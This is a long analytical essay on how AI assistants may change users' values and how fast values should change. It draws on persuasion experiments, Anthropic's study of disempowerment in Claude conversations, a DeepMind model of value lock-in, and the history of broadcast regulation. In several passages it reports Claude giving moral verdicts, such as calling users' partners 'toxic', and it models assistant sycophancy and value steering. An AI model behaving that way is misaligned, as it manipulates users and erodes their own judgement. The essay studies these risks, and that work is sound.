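Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to write with an AI or argue with it, using the same model, topics and direction of bias for both activities. Within each activity, some people would get no warning, some a notice about mistakes, and some Orchinik and Rand's notice about motives. Everyone would then answer the same attitude questions and make the same real choice, such as dividing a donation between opposing campaigns.

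Suppose the AI moves unwarned people by 10 points in both activities, a warning halves this in argument but does nothing in co-writing, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap between the two warning effects, the researchers would need in each group

*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 502

The factor is 4 because the estimate is a difference between two differences, and all four group averages add uncertainty. Six groups would take about 3,000 people, slightly fewer than Orchinik and Rand recruited.

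If both warnings failed only among the writers, co-writing itself would be the obstacle. If the warning about motives worked in both activities and the warning about mistakes worked in neither, the obstacle would be the wording. A larger version of the study could have half of each group write down their own opinion first, as Naaman does before he asks AI for help. If the warnings then began to work for the writers, people could protect themselves with a habit that takes two minutes.

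### Warnings as a partisan tool

The person who writes a warning may also want to influence its readers. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three exchanges to talk each person out of that belief.

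Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. A milder warning reduced the effect by 23%. Both warnings reduced it significantly more than an even-handed notice that AI systems may still show bias despite their designers' efforts.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued harder, which suggests they were defending their side rather than losing interest. Their trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly, whereas trust did not fall among Orchinik and Rand's participants.

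DiGiuseppe and Robison added only facts and authentic photographs to this warning. Republicans read that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and given money to Democrats, and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him pictured with Trump. A campaigner from either party could therefore portray the same company as the enemy using only true information.

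In this experiment, the warning weakened the effect of a correction. A politician whose claims an assistant keeps contradicting has a motive to call it biased, and the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" has already made that charge familiar. The tactic has limits, since even the strongest warning left nearly three-quarters of the AI's effect in place. A legislature that wanted compulsory warnings could reduce the danger by requiring the same general wording for every company and user.

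### Advice without reasons

A user who doesn't suspect that an assistant is influencing her might still be safe if she weighed its reasons and rejected the poor ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people do this in three British experiments using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300.

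In the first experiment, 189 people read AI-written advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher called Frederick Shields. They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice had the same effect on their judgements under either name. In the second, 490 people first asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. It gave half of them deliberately useless answers, such as advising one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. These people thought poorly of AdviceAI, yet its later, sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else.

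The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. AdviceAI told 663 people to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop to the higher bidder. One version of the advice gave plausible reasons, another gave no reasons and only restated the situation, and a third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. The advice without reasons moved people about seven points out of 100 towards the selfish choice, and adding plausible reasons had no detectable further effect. Advice with absurd reasons moved people seven points the other way.

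Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice when it "seems good enough" and reject it when something is obviously wrong with it. People notice a problem when advice refers to a sentient laptop, but they probably won't notice when it leaves out a relevant consideration. Requiring assistants to explain their moral advice may therefore protect users less than hoped, because an explanation only has to avoid obvious flaws to be accepted.

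The evidence for deference is not conclusive. The version without reasons included both prices, and the extra $100 is the main selfish reason for breaking the promise, so readers may still have been weighing a reason. The result also differs from the political experiments, in which the number of factual claims predicted most of the persuasion. People may need new facts to change their minds about housing policy, whereas they already understand what it means to let down an uncle. If so, the assistant's verdict would influence the woman with the dishonest brother more than its arguments would.

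### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments cannot show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto.

One paper describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her realising, into thinking that economic needs should come before the forest, which distorts her value judgement. Or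 she might ask it to draft a public comment and submit one that misstates her position, which distorts her action.

Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor uses it well. A conversation therefore counts as potentially distorting when a user delegates a moral judgement to Claude, even if she would have reached the same verdict alone.

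A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild, regularly treating it as the arbiter of right and wrong as moderate, and systematically outsourcing moral judgement to it as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with a human's "severe".

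| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that distortion had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues note that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. But small classification errors can greatly skew rates this low. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

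About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In the moral cases, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed it. Claude sometimes called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without helping the users work out what they wanted from the relationship.

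The empty cell in the table is weak evidence of how often value judgements become distorted, because the researchers counted a case only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation. Within an hour, a user may regret sending a message that Claude wrote, but they may never regret a change in their standards.

### A rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends by classifying more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

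Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise. But the increase happened over months, and a change in the model alone should have shown up at once. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Better software alone could have produced a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 40 have potential for distortion and 600 are complaints about broken code. If the model improves and the complaints fall to 300, the same 40 conversations rise from 4% to 5.7% of the ratings. A shift between topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause, and it is unclear from the sample whether it happened among users who never leave ratings.

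### Why users approve

In the same sample, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The finding is a problem for the view that customers can be relied on to discipline companies.

Approval depended on whether users saw a problem. Ratings were still above average when the transcript showed that someone had adopted a false belief, but well below average when it showed a distorted action or value judgement. This is probably because the researchers often identified distorted actions and judgements by the user's regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious assistant.

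Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the approval. It might expose a flaw in training models on short-term preferences, which capture how an answer feels but not its later effects. Or it might reflect a robust human desire to defer.

The researchers tested part of the first reading on Anthropic's preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts inviting Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those picked stayed roughly level as the batches grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured them. The preference model evidently did not push Claude strongly towards such answers, but it did not discourage them either.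 A company that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings might get a worse result.

People with regrets gave low ratings, which favours the first reading, at least for actions. A man who sends his girlfriend a message that Claude wrote and then feels "it wasn't me" had no lasting wish for Claude to speak for him. The second reading is harder to dismiss for moral verdicts. Users asked for these verdicts repeatedly, and Landes and colleagues found that people follow a bare recommendation as readily as a reasoned one. People also took such questions to priests and older relatives long before AI, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself.

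Each reading could be true of some people, and a company could find out how many fit each. It could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant that gives moral verdicts or one that first asks what matters to them, then collect ratings immediately and again three months later. If people who received verdicts later wished they had decided for themselves, the company would have good reason to train on the later ratings. If they remained satisfied, withholding verdicts for their own good would override their considered preference. Even then, the assistant might already have changed the values that shaped their later ratings.

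## Whether fast value change is worse than slow

Anyone who wants to control the pace of value change needs a view of which pace is good. One fear is that assistants will change people's values too quickly for anyone to reflect on or correct the change. Teng and colleagues, who ran the experiment on moral ratings, warn that people who adopt an AI's judgements could lose their foundational values and the diversity of their views. The opposite fear is that assistants will hold people to the values they already have, so that moral change slows or stops.

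A single assistant could give grounds for concern about both fast and slow value change. Suppose the woman with the dishonest brother tells her assistant that family comes first, and it stores this as a note. If the company's defaults favour reporting tax fraud, she may change her mind within months. If instead the assistant bases every later answer on the note, it may still be giving her advice that assumes she is loyal to her brother ten years after she began to doubt that loyalty.

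### The case against freezing values

Some experiences change people in ways they can't assess beforehand. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) compares someone deciding whether to have a first child to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she can't know what seeing red is like, so she can't know how much she will value it. A prospective parent is in the same position, and parenthood may also replace her core preferences. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally make this choice by imagining what having a child would be like for them.

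An assistant that ranks a user's options by her present values has the same problem, however well it knows her. Paul's argument doesn't imply that people should seek out changes in their values, which can also be for the worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and others more callous.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) asks which values a person should use to make decisions if her values may change. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. He argues that she should rely on her present beliefs about the facts, but judge each outcome by a weighted average of how much her different selves value it.

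One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values self-direction too much to enjoy police work now, but knows that police training would probably make her more conformist. Suppose, with invented scores, that she rates the conservation job at 7 and the police job at 4, and would rate the police job at 7.5 after training. If *k* is the weight of the selves who share her present values, the police job scores

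4*k* + 7.5(1 − *k*)

This exceeds 7 only if *k* is below one-seventh. An assistant that used only her present values would set *k* at 1 and advise her not to join the police, while one that used only the values she would end up with would set *k* at 0 and advise her to join.

Pettigrew lets the weight given to a past or future self depend on how closely it is connected to the present one, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values. Past selves can therefore keep some weight, and a future self with very different values may get less. This gives a person some reason to prefer gradual change, even though Pettigrew rejects deciding by present values alone.

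Pettigrew's later paper *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) criticises the idea that a person should choose the best plan by her present preferences and then follow it exactly. If the plan covered her whole life, she could never act on a new preference, and he asks why the "dead hand of the past" should control her so tightly. But he also imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. Like Elsa's approval of her jazz cult, his approval doesn't make the methods acceptable.

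### The case for slowness

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), thought that customs contain more practical knowledge than one generation could work out by reasoning, because people have tried and corrected them over centuries. A society that discards them all at once cannot know what it is giving up. For example, a strong norm of family loyalty may protect a tax cheat, but it may also ensure that somebody takes him in after prison. Burke still supported some major changes, including England's revolution of 1688 and the American Revolution.

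Slow value change can prolong harm to the people waiting for it. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the British slave trade "gradually", and the trade continued until 1807. Historians dispute whether a faster plan could have passed, but the delay harmed the Africans who were enslaved in those years, and they had not asked for it.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues for slowness without relying on tradition. In *Social Acceleration*, he describes modern people as standing on "slipping slopes", where they have to keep speeding up their lives and technology because the ground is moving. According to Zantvoort, who summarises his argument for a history of ideas blog, Rosa thinks technology, the economy and society now change too fast for democratic deliberation to control them. The result is a "frenetic standstill", in which everything moves but nothing really changes. AI assistants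 fit his account well, since a company can change a default several times before a citizens' panel finishes hearing evidence. Another response would be to make democratic institutions faster, but people may need a certain amount of time to hear each other out.

Slowness also makes mistakes easier to correct, though less so than one might expect. Suppose a survey can detect a shift in values only once it reaches 3 points, and a society then needs two years to respond. Before the response takes effect, values will have moved by

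3 + (2 × pace) points

At 1.5 points a year this comes to 6 points, and at 0.3 points a year to 3.6. The slower drift does less damage, but the survey takes ten years to detect it and only two to detect the faster one. By then some people will have grown up with the new values and see nothing to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* similarly notes that love can transform someone through a series of steps, such as a smile or a coffee, that are not transformative in themselves. More sensitive surveys would reduce the damage at either speed, whereas slowing all change would also delay the improvements.

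### How an assistant can hold values back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, provide a mathematical model of the second fear. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind and published the model in July. They imagine a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. The model has six main quantities:

- *V* is the user's values.
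- *M* is the assistant's model of those values.
- *E* is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions.
- *α* is the strength with which the assistant pulls the user towards *M*.
- *λ* is how fast the assistant updates *M*.
- *w* is how fast the user learns from the environment.

In their simulations, each person's values consist of 60 numbers, but one is enough to show how the model works. It could be a scale on which −1 means always putting family first and 1 means always putting the law first. Two differential equations give the rates at which the user's values and the assistant's model of them change:

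d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

The user's values move towards those that suit her circumstances and towards the assistant's picture of her. That picture is updated with a delay, so it always reflects values she used to hold, and the assistant pulls her back towards them.

Suppose the environment moves at a steady speed *v*. Eventually *V* and *M* move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. Setting the second rate equal to *v* gives *V* − *M* = *v*/*λ*. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = −*αv*/*λ* + *w*(*E* − *V*), and rearranging gives the user's lag:

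*E* − *V* = *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

The table shows the lag with the researchers' default values of *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002. The last two columns are further calculations from the same equations.

| Pull (*α*) | Updating speed (*λ*) | Lag | Steps behind the environment | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 |
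| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 | 16 |

An assistant with the default pull of 0.1 doubles the lag, and a pull of 0.5 multiplies it by six. Faster updating removes most of the harm. The lag grows further if the assistant also filters what the user learns about the world. If half of what she perceives of her environment is the assistant's picture of her, the lag in the second row rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

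In the basic model, the result is a delay, though Tomašev and colleagues call it value lock-in. In every row of the table, the user's values eventually change as fast as the environment does, but lag behind it. The researchers also prove that the effects of any sudden shock eventually fade. In one of their simulations, a population with a pull of 0.5 seems trapped after a shock, but the run ends 120 steps later. According to the equations, about 37% of the gap would remain then and would keep shrinking. Still, if a step were a month, a lag of 120 steps would be ten years.

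Change slows down permanently if the environment itself depends on what people value, as it does when laws follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If *κ* is how strongly institutions follow the public, the long-run speed of change is

*v* / [1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)]

where *v* is now the speed that outside forces such as new technology would produce alone. Suppose *κ* is 0.05. Society then moves at half that speed without assistants, a third of it with a pull of 0.1, and a seventh of it with a pull of 0.5.

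### The trust trap

One might expect people to abandon an assistant that holds them back. In the model, the probability that someone uses her assistant depends on how well it matches her:

probability of use = exp[−*γ*(*V* − *M*)²]

where *γ* is her sensitivity to a mismatch, which the researchers set at 5. With steady change and *λ* = 0.1, the mismatch is *v*/*λ*, or 0.02, however strong the pull is. The probability of use is therefore 99.8% both for a user who lags by 0.08 and for one who lags by 0.24. She judges the assistant by how well it fits her and sees no problem, because both of them are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap.

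Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the mismatch between a person's values and the assistant's picture of them. The model multiplies *γ* by (1 − *s*), where *s* runs from 0 for no sycophancy to nearly 1. Suppose a woman's values change suddenly after a bereavement, leaving a mismatch of 0.5. Without sycophancy, the probability that she uses the assistant falls to 29%. With *s* at 0.8, it falls only to 78%, because the assistant agrees with whatever she says while still relying on its old picture of her.

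The equations capture only part of this trap. In the researchers' account, trust leads to use, use leads to influence, and influence keeps the user close to the assistant. But in the equations, use affects only how many tasks she delegates. The assistant's pull stays the same however often she uses it, even if she stops. Multiplying *α* by the probability of use would make the pull depend on use. If a frank assistant and a sycophantic one both started with a pull of 0.1, the bereaved woman would then face a pull of about 0.03 from the frank one and 0.08 from the sycophantic one.

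Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull when its user falls behind the environment. In their simulation this works better if the assistant also updates its picture of her faster. Otherwise, once the pull returns to normal, the assistant draws her back toward its picture of her from before the shock. However, the assistant would have to know *E* to tell that she had fallen behind, so the company would first have to decide what her values ought to be. They accept that a real system would need some substitute signal in place of *E*.

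A company could more easily let old notes expire, or ask users once a year whether the notes still describe them. Either change would raise *λ* without anyone judging the user's values. Either could also go too far, since an assistant that follows every passing mood is doing what Lang calls "chasing the horizon".

### When the assistant has the company's values

Real assistants also follow rules and character descriptions that a company has written. Tomašev and colleagues cover this in an appendix, where the assistant's picture of the user is partly drawn towards a fixed set of developer values. The following illustration is not one of their results but an extreme case of that extension. The assistant ignores the user's own values and always stands for a company's value *c*, while the environment stays constant:

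d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*c* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

The user's values stop changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

*V* = (*αc* + *wE*)/(*α* + *w*)

With *α* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, a person's values settle two-thirds of the way from *E* to *c*. The remaining distance shrinks by 15% per step, three times the 5% rate at which they would approach *E* without an assistant. Suppose a woman's circumstances favour putting family first (−1) and the company's value is putting the law first (1). She ends up at one-third, on the law's side of the scale, and covers half the distance in about five steps.

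A personalised assistant can therefore slow value change, while a centrally steered one can speed it up and alter where it ends. But if the environment later starts to move, the centrally steered assistant holds users' values to a third of the environment's speed, so they fall further behind with every step. This is closer to true lock-in than anything in the table. The company can prevent this by revising *c*, as OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their documents, but two-thirds of each revision would eventually pass into users' values.

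Central steering also makes groups more alike. Suppose one community's circumstances favour a value of 1, another's favour −1, and the company's value is a neutral 0. With the same numbers, the communities end up at one-third and minus one-third, even if their members never meet. The effect would be weaker if the assistant also adapted to its users, as today's assistants do. Nobody knows whether the steering or the adaptation is stronger in practice.

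### Evidence of lock-in

A different model produces lock-in that never fades. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider people who consult an AI that learns from those same people. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told it earlier. She therefore counts her own opinion twice, the AI learns the strengthened opinion, and the cycle repeats. The group becomes permanently confident of a false belief if

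number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving another's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for a billion users. The proof also concerns a quantity with a true answer, which a question about family loyalty may not have.

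They then ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the copies' own opinions. On all four topics, the copies converged on an extreme view. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, which limits what the result can show about people.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using a public collection of about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety were lower after updates, but only two differences were statistically significant. The researchers do not know what caused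 the drops. People may have begun using the newer models for a narrower range of tasks, which would reduce the variety of their messages without changing their values.

### What the DeepMind model takes for granted

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, with steady change, any increase in an assistant's pull makes its user worse off. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, because in the basic model an assistant can only pull someone's values back. A real assistant could also help a person understand her changing circumstances, which would raise *w*. If it doubled *w* from 0.05 to 0.1 while pulling with a strength of 0.1, her lag would be 0.04, the same as without an assistant.

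Nobody has measured these quantities in real people, and a step does not correspond to any particular length of time. The persuasion experiments don't provide an estimate of *α*, because they measured movement towards a position researchers had chosen, whereas *α* measures a pull towards the user's own past. Researchers could look for that pull among students starting university, whose circumstances change quickly. Half the students could get an assistant that kept a profile from their last year at school, and the other half one that updated its profile weekly. If the first group's values changed more slowly over the year, the difference would help estimate *α*.

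The simulations also keep the same people throughout, while in real societies much moral change happens as younger generations replace older ones. Values can also change without any pull. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models assistants that restrict what their users can do, which makes promises to cooperate credible. This leads people who cooperate only when others do to start cooperating, but selfish people gain a material advantage and their share of the population grows. In populations that begin with both types, people eventually stop using the assistants. Letting people refuse to deal with one another sometimes prevents this.

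The most serious problem is that the model assumes a best set of values for each environment and counts any distance from that set as a loss. Suppose a government starts persecuting a minority, and people who inform on their neighbours get better jobs. In the model, *E* moves towards informing, and a man who won't inform counts as badly adapted. An assistant that kept reminding him of his old values would lower his score, but it might save his neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful drift from useful adaptation, and that stronger ties to past values may sometimes protect people.

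A lag of 0.24 could therefore reflect a failure to learn or a refusal to go along with something wrong, and neither the size of the lag nor the speed of change shows which. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes judging changes in a person's values by whether they are, among other things, coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Speed isn't one of these standards, but it affects whether people can meet them, because checking facts and reflecting both take time.

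## What happened when governments controlled broadcasting

Governments controlled when and how television entered people's homes far more directly than most have controlled the arrival of AI assistants. Some delayed it, some told stations what kinds of views to air, and many owned or funded the main broadcaster. Because television reached different places in different years, economists could compare those places to measure how it changed people's behavior.

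### An American freeze and a South African refusal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, approved commercial television in July 1941, but the war soon halted station construction. The FCC issued more than 100 licences between 1946 and 1948, then realised that it had left too little space between neighbouring markets, so their signals interfered. It stopped issuing licences from September 1948 until April 1952 while it revised its plan for where stations could operate. Half the population already lived within reach of a station by 1950, according to *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006), so the freeze mostly delayed television in smaller cities and the countryside.

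The FCC had a technical problem that engineers could measure, and it could lift the freeze once it had a better plan for the spectrum. A regulator who froze a new feature of AI assistants to protect people's values would have no comparable way to tell when to lift the freeze.

South Africa's government kept television out for ideological reasons. In 1964 Albert Hertzog, the minister responsible for broadcasting, confirmed that the country would not have it, according to South African History Online's *Dr Albert Hertzog confirms that television would not be introduced*. A former Reuters correspondent recalls in The Baron's *Moon landing* (2019) that Hertzog argued South Africa would have to import films showing "race mixing" and that advertising would make Africans dissatisfied with their lot. Time's *Apartheid Television* quotes him calling television "a deadly weapon" against the white man's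 morale. Hendrik Verwoerd, prime minister until 1966, compared television to poison gas and atomic bombs, htxt reports.

*Seeing Stars* (Bevan, 2008) describes how the South African government's refusal to allow television collapsed. After an assassin killed Verwoerd, his more pragmatic successor, John Vorster, dropped Hertzog from the cabinet. By 1969 a household with a television set and a rooftop dish costing 150 rand could pick up foreign satellite broadcasts, which the government could not censor. In July of that year some 600 million people watched the moon landing live, while South Africans listened on the radio. About twenty of them flew to London to watch it in a hotel. Within days, 67,000 people had attended free screenings of the footage. Nearly all the screenings were for whites only. The first one for everyone else drew 6,000 people to a hall with 500 seats, and the organisers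 cancelled it after several injuries.

Five months later the government appointed a commission under Piet Meyer, the head of the state broadcaster and until then an opponent of television. The government required any service the commission recommended to be under state control. Bevan (2008), in *The Meyer Commission of Inquiry*, quotes the commission's argument that the country needed its own television to protect "the South African way of life" from foreign satellites. The commission proposed a service with a Christian character, first for whites and later for black viewers in their own languages. It also pointed out that South Africans had benefited from waiting because they could buy colour sets from the start. Nationwide broadcasts began in January 1976.

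Defenders of the market worry that officials will hold back a moral change because they judge it by the standards of their own time, and Hertzog did this. His ban on television lasted only until the government expected to lose control of what people watched whether it allowed television or not. It is hard to say how much the delay affected South Africans' values, because no part of the country had television and researchers therefore had no similar places with it to use as a comparison.

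### What the places that waited reveal

The American freeze did create such a comparison, by accident. In many markets the share of households with a television rose from nothing to 70% in about five years, and even in 1950 those households watched for four and a half hours a day. Because signals travelled roughly 100 miles, some rural counties got television early only because they lay near a big city. Newton County, Indiana, with 27 people per square mile, was in Chicago's market. Gentzkow could compare counties like it with similar ones that waited years longer. He used records of voter turnout in about 3,000 counties, and his basic equation was, in simplified form,

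turnout = county's usual level + regional trend + *b* × years since the first station opened

Matthew Gentzkow's "Television and Voter Turnout" found that television reduced turnout by about 2% per decade in elections without a presidential race, which accounts for half of the decline in turnout in those elections since the 1950s. The effect in presidential years was smaller and could have been due to chance.

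The likely cause was that television drew people away from newspapers and radio. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. They were also about 25 points less likely to be able to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. Television offered much better entertainment than earlier media but little news of local politics. An experiment that tested whether a television programme changed viewers' opinions would not have detected this effect.

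Brazilian television came closer to changing values. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied the spread of Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all the country's soap operas, across 3,475 areas between 1970 and 1991. In 115 of the soaps, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, while the average Brazilian woman was having about six in 1970 and three in 1991.

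After Globo's signal arrived, the probability that a woman would give birth in a given year fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 6%. There was no decline before the signal arrived, which suggests that Globo was not simply expanding into places where birth rates were already falling. The fall was largest among poorer women and those over 35, and the researchers found none among women under 25. *Mass Media and Social Change* (La Ferrara, 2015) equates the effect in the study's final version to that of 1.6 extra years of schooling.

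A rival network that relied on imported shows had no detectable effect on how many children women had, which suggests that Globo's effect didn't come simply from women spending their evenings watching television. Parents also named their children after soap characters. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*, the chance that an area's 20 most popular baby names included a character from that year's soaps was 33% in areas that received Globo and 8.5% in areas that didn't.

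On a rough calculation, Globo accounts for at most about 7% of the fall in Brazil's fertility rate between 1970 and 1991. A woman who lived in an area with its signal for all 35 years from age 15 to 49 would have had about 0.2 fewer children (0.006 × 35), while the national rate fell by 2.9 children per woman.

Globo also shows how little a government may control even when it chooses the broadcaster. The military regime that took power in 1964 promoted the network to unify the country and control political information, and it subsidised loans for television sets. The regime was more interested in populating remote border areas than in family planning. But several of Globo's writers were in political trouble with the regime, and they wrote women's independence, adultery and criticism of machismo into their plots. The censors looked for political dissent, and they did not stop a change in the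 idea of a normal family.

In India, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed women in 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, while cable television reached 21 of them. Where it arrived, women became less accepting of domestic violence, expressed less preference for sons, had more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Jensen and Oster judged some of these effects equivalent to about five years of education. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV*, reproduced most of the results from the original data, but they found no effect on women without education. When they built the measures differently, the effect on attitudes to violence shrank and the effect on women's autonomy weakened. They also doubted that the sample was large enough, because a few unusual villages among the 21 that got cable could change the results a good deal.

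Still, changes in attitudes within a year or two of cable's arrival are better evidence about values than changes in turnout or births, which can happen for other reasons. All three studies compare places that got television earlier with places that got it later. They show that the date of arrival mattered, but because none compares a fast arrival with a slow one, they can't show that a gradual introduction would have led to better values.

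These studies also suggest that a delay postpones good and bad effects alike. Gentzkow's equation implies that a county's turnout would have been about 0.8% higher if television had arrived four years later. A four-year freeze on cable in the Indian villages would have left some women accepting beatings for four years longer. An official deciding on either delay would not have known whether to expect good or bad effects.

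### The Fairness Doctrine and its limits

From 1949 the FCC tried to influence what Americans heard and when they could hear it. Its Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them.

The case that upheld the fairness doctrine began in 1964, when a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station wanted him to pay. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with Cook because more people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies could carry. Whoever got a licence kept others off the air, so the government could require the licence holder to share airtime. The Court added that it would reconsider if such rules reduced the coverage of controversial subjects.

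Five years later the Court ruled that newspapers, unlike broadcasters, could not be required to carry replies. Florida law gave candidates a right to reply when a newspaper attacked them, and the Miami Herald refused to print a reply from Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court considered at length the argument that a few owners now controlled the press and that new competitors could hardly get started. It struck down the law anyway, because the government may not tell editors what to print. It also thought that a paper facing the cost of printing replies might avoid controversy.

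By 1985 the FCC itself believed that the fairness doctrine discouraged broadcasters from airing controversial programmes. Some stations told it they had dropped such programmes to avoid complaints, legal fees and having to give opponents free airtime. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, and President Ronald Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law.

Stations had an interest in telling the FCC this, so their behaviour after 1987 is better evidence. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The timing fits the chilling explanation, but some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, because AM stations were losing their music listeners to FM and cheap satellite links let one talk-show host reach hundreds of stations. Listeners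 also didn't necessarily hear more points of view, since a station that replaced music with three hours of one conservative host broadcast more political speech, but possibly from only one side.

The doctrine had one clear success in Jackson, Mississippi, where the television station WLBT promoted segregation and cut off network programmes about civil rights. A church organisation and black residents challenged its licence, which the FCC renewed more than once until a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1969. Politicians could also use the doctrine against their critics. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that Democrats had helped Cook as part of a campaign to use fairness complaints against right-wing radio stations.

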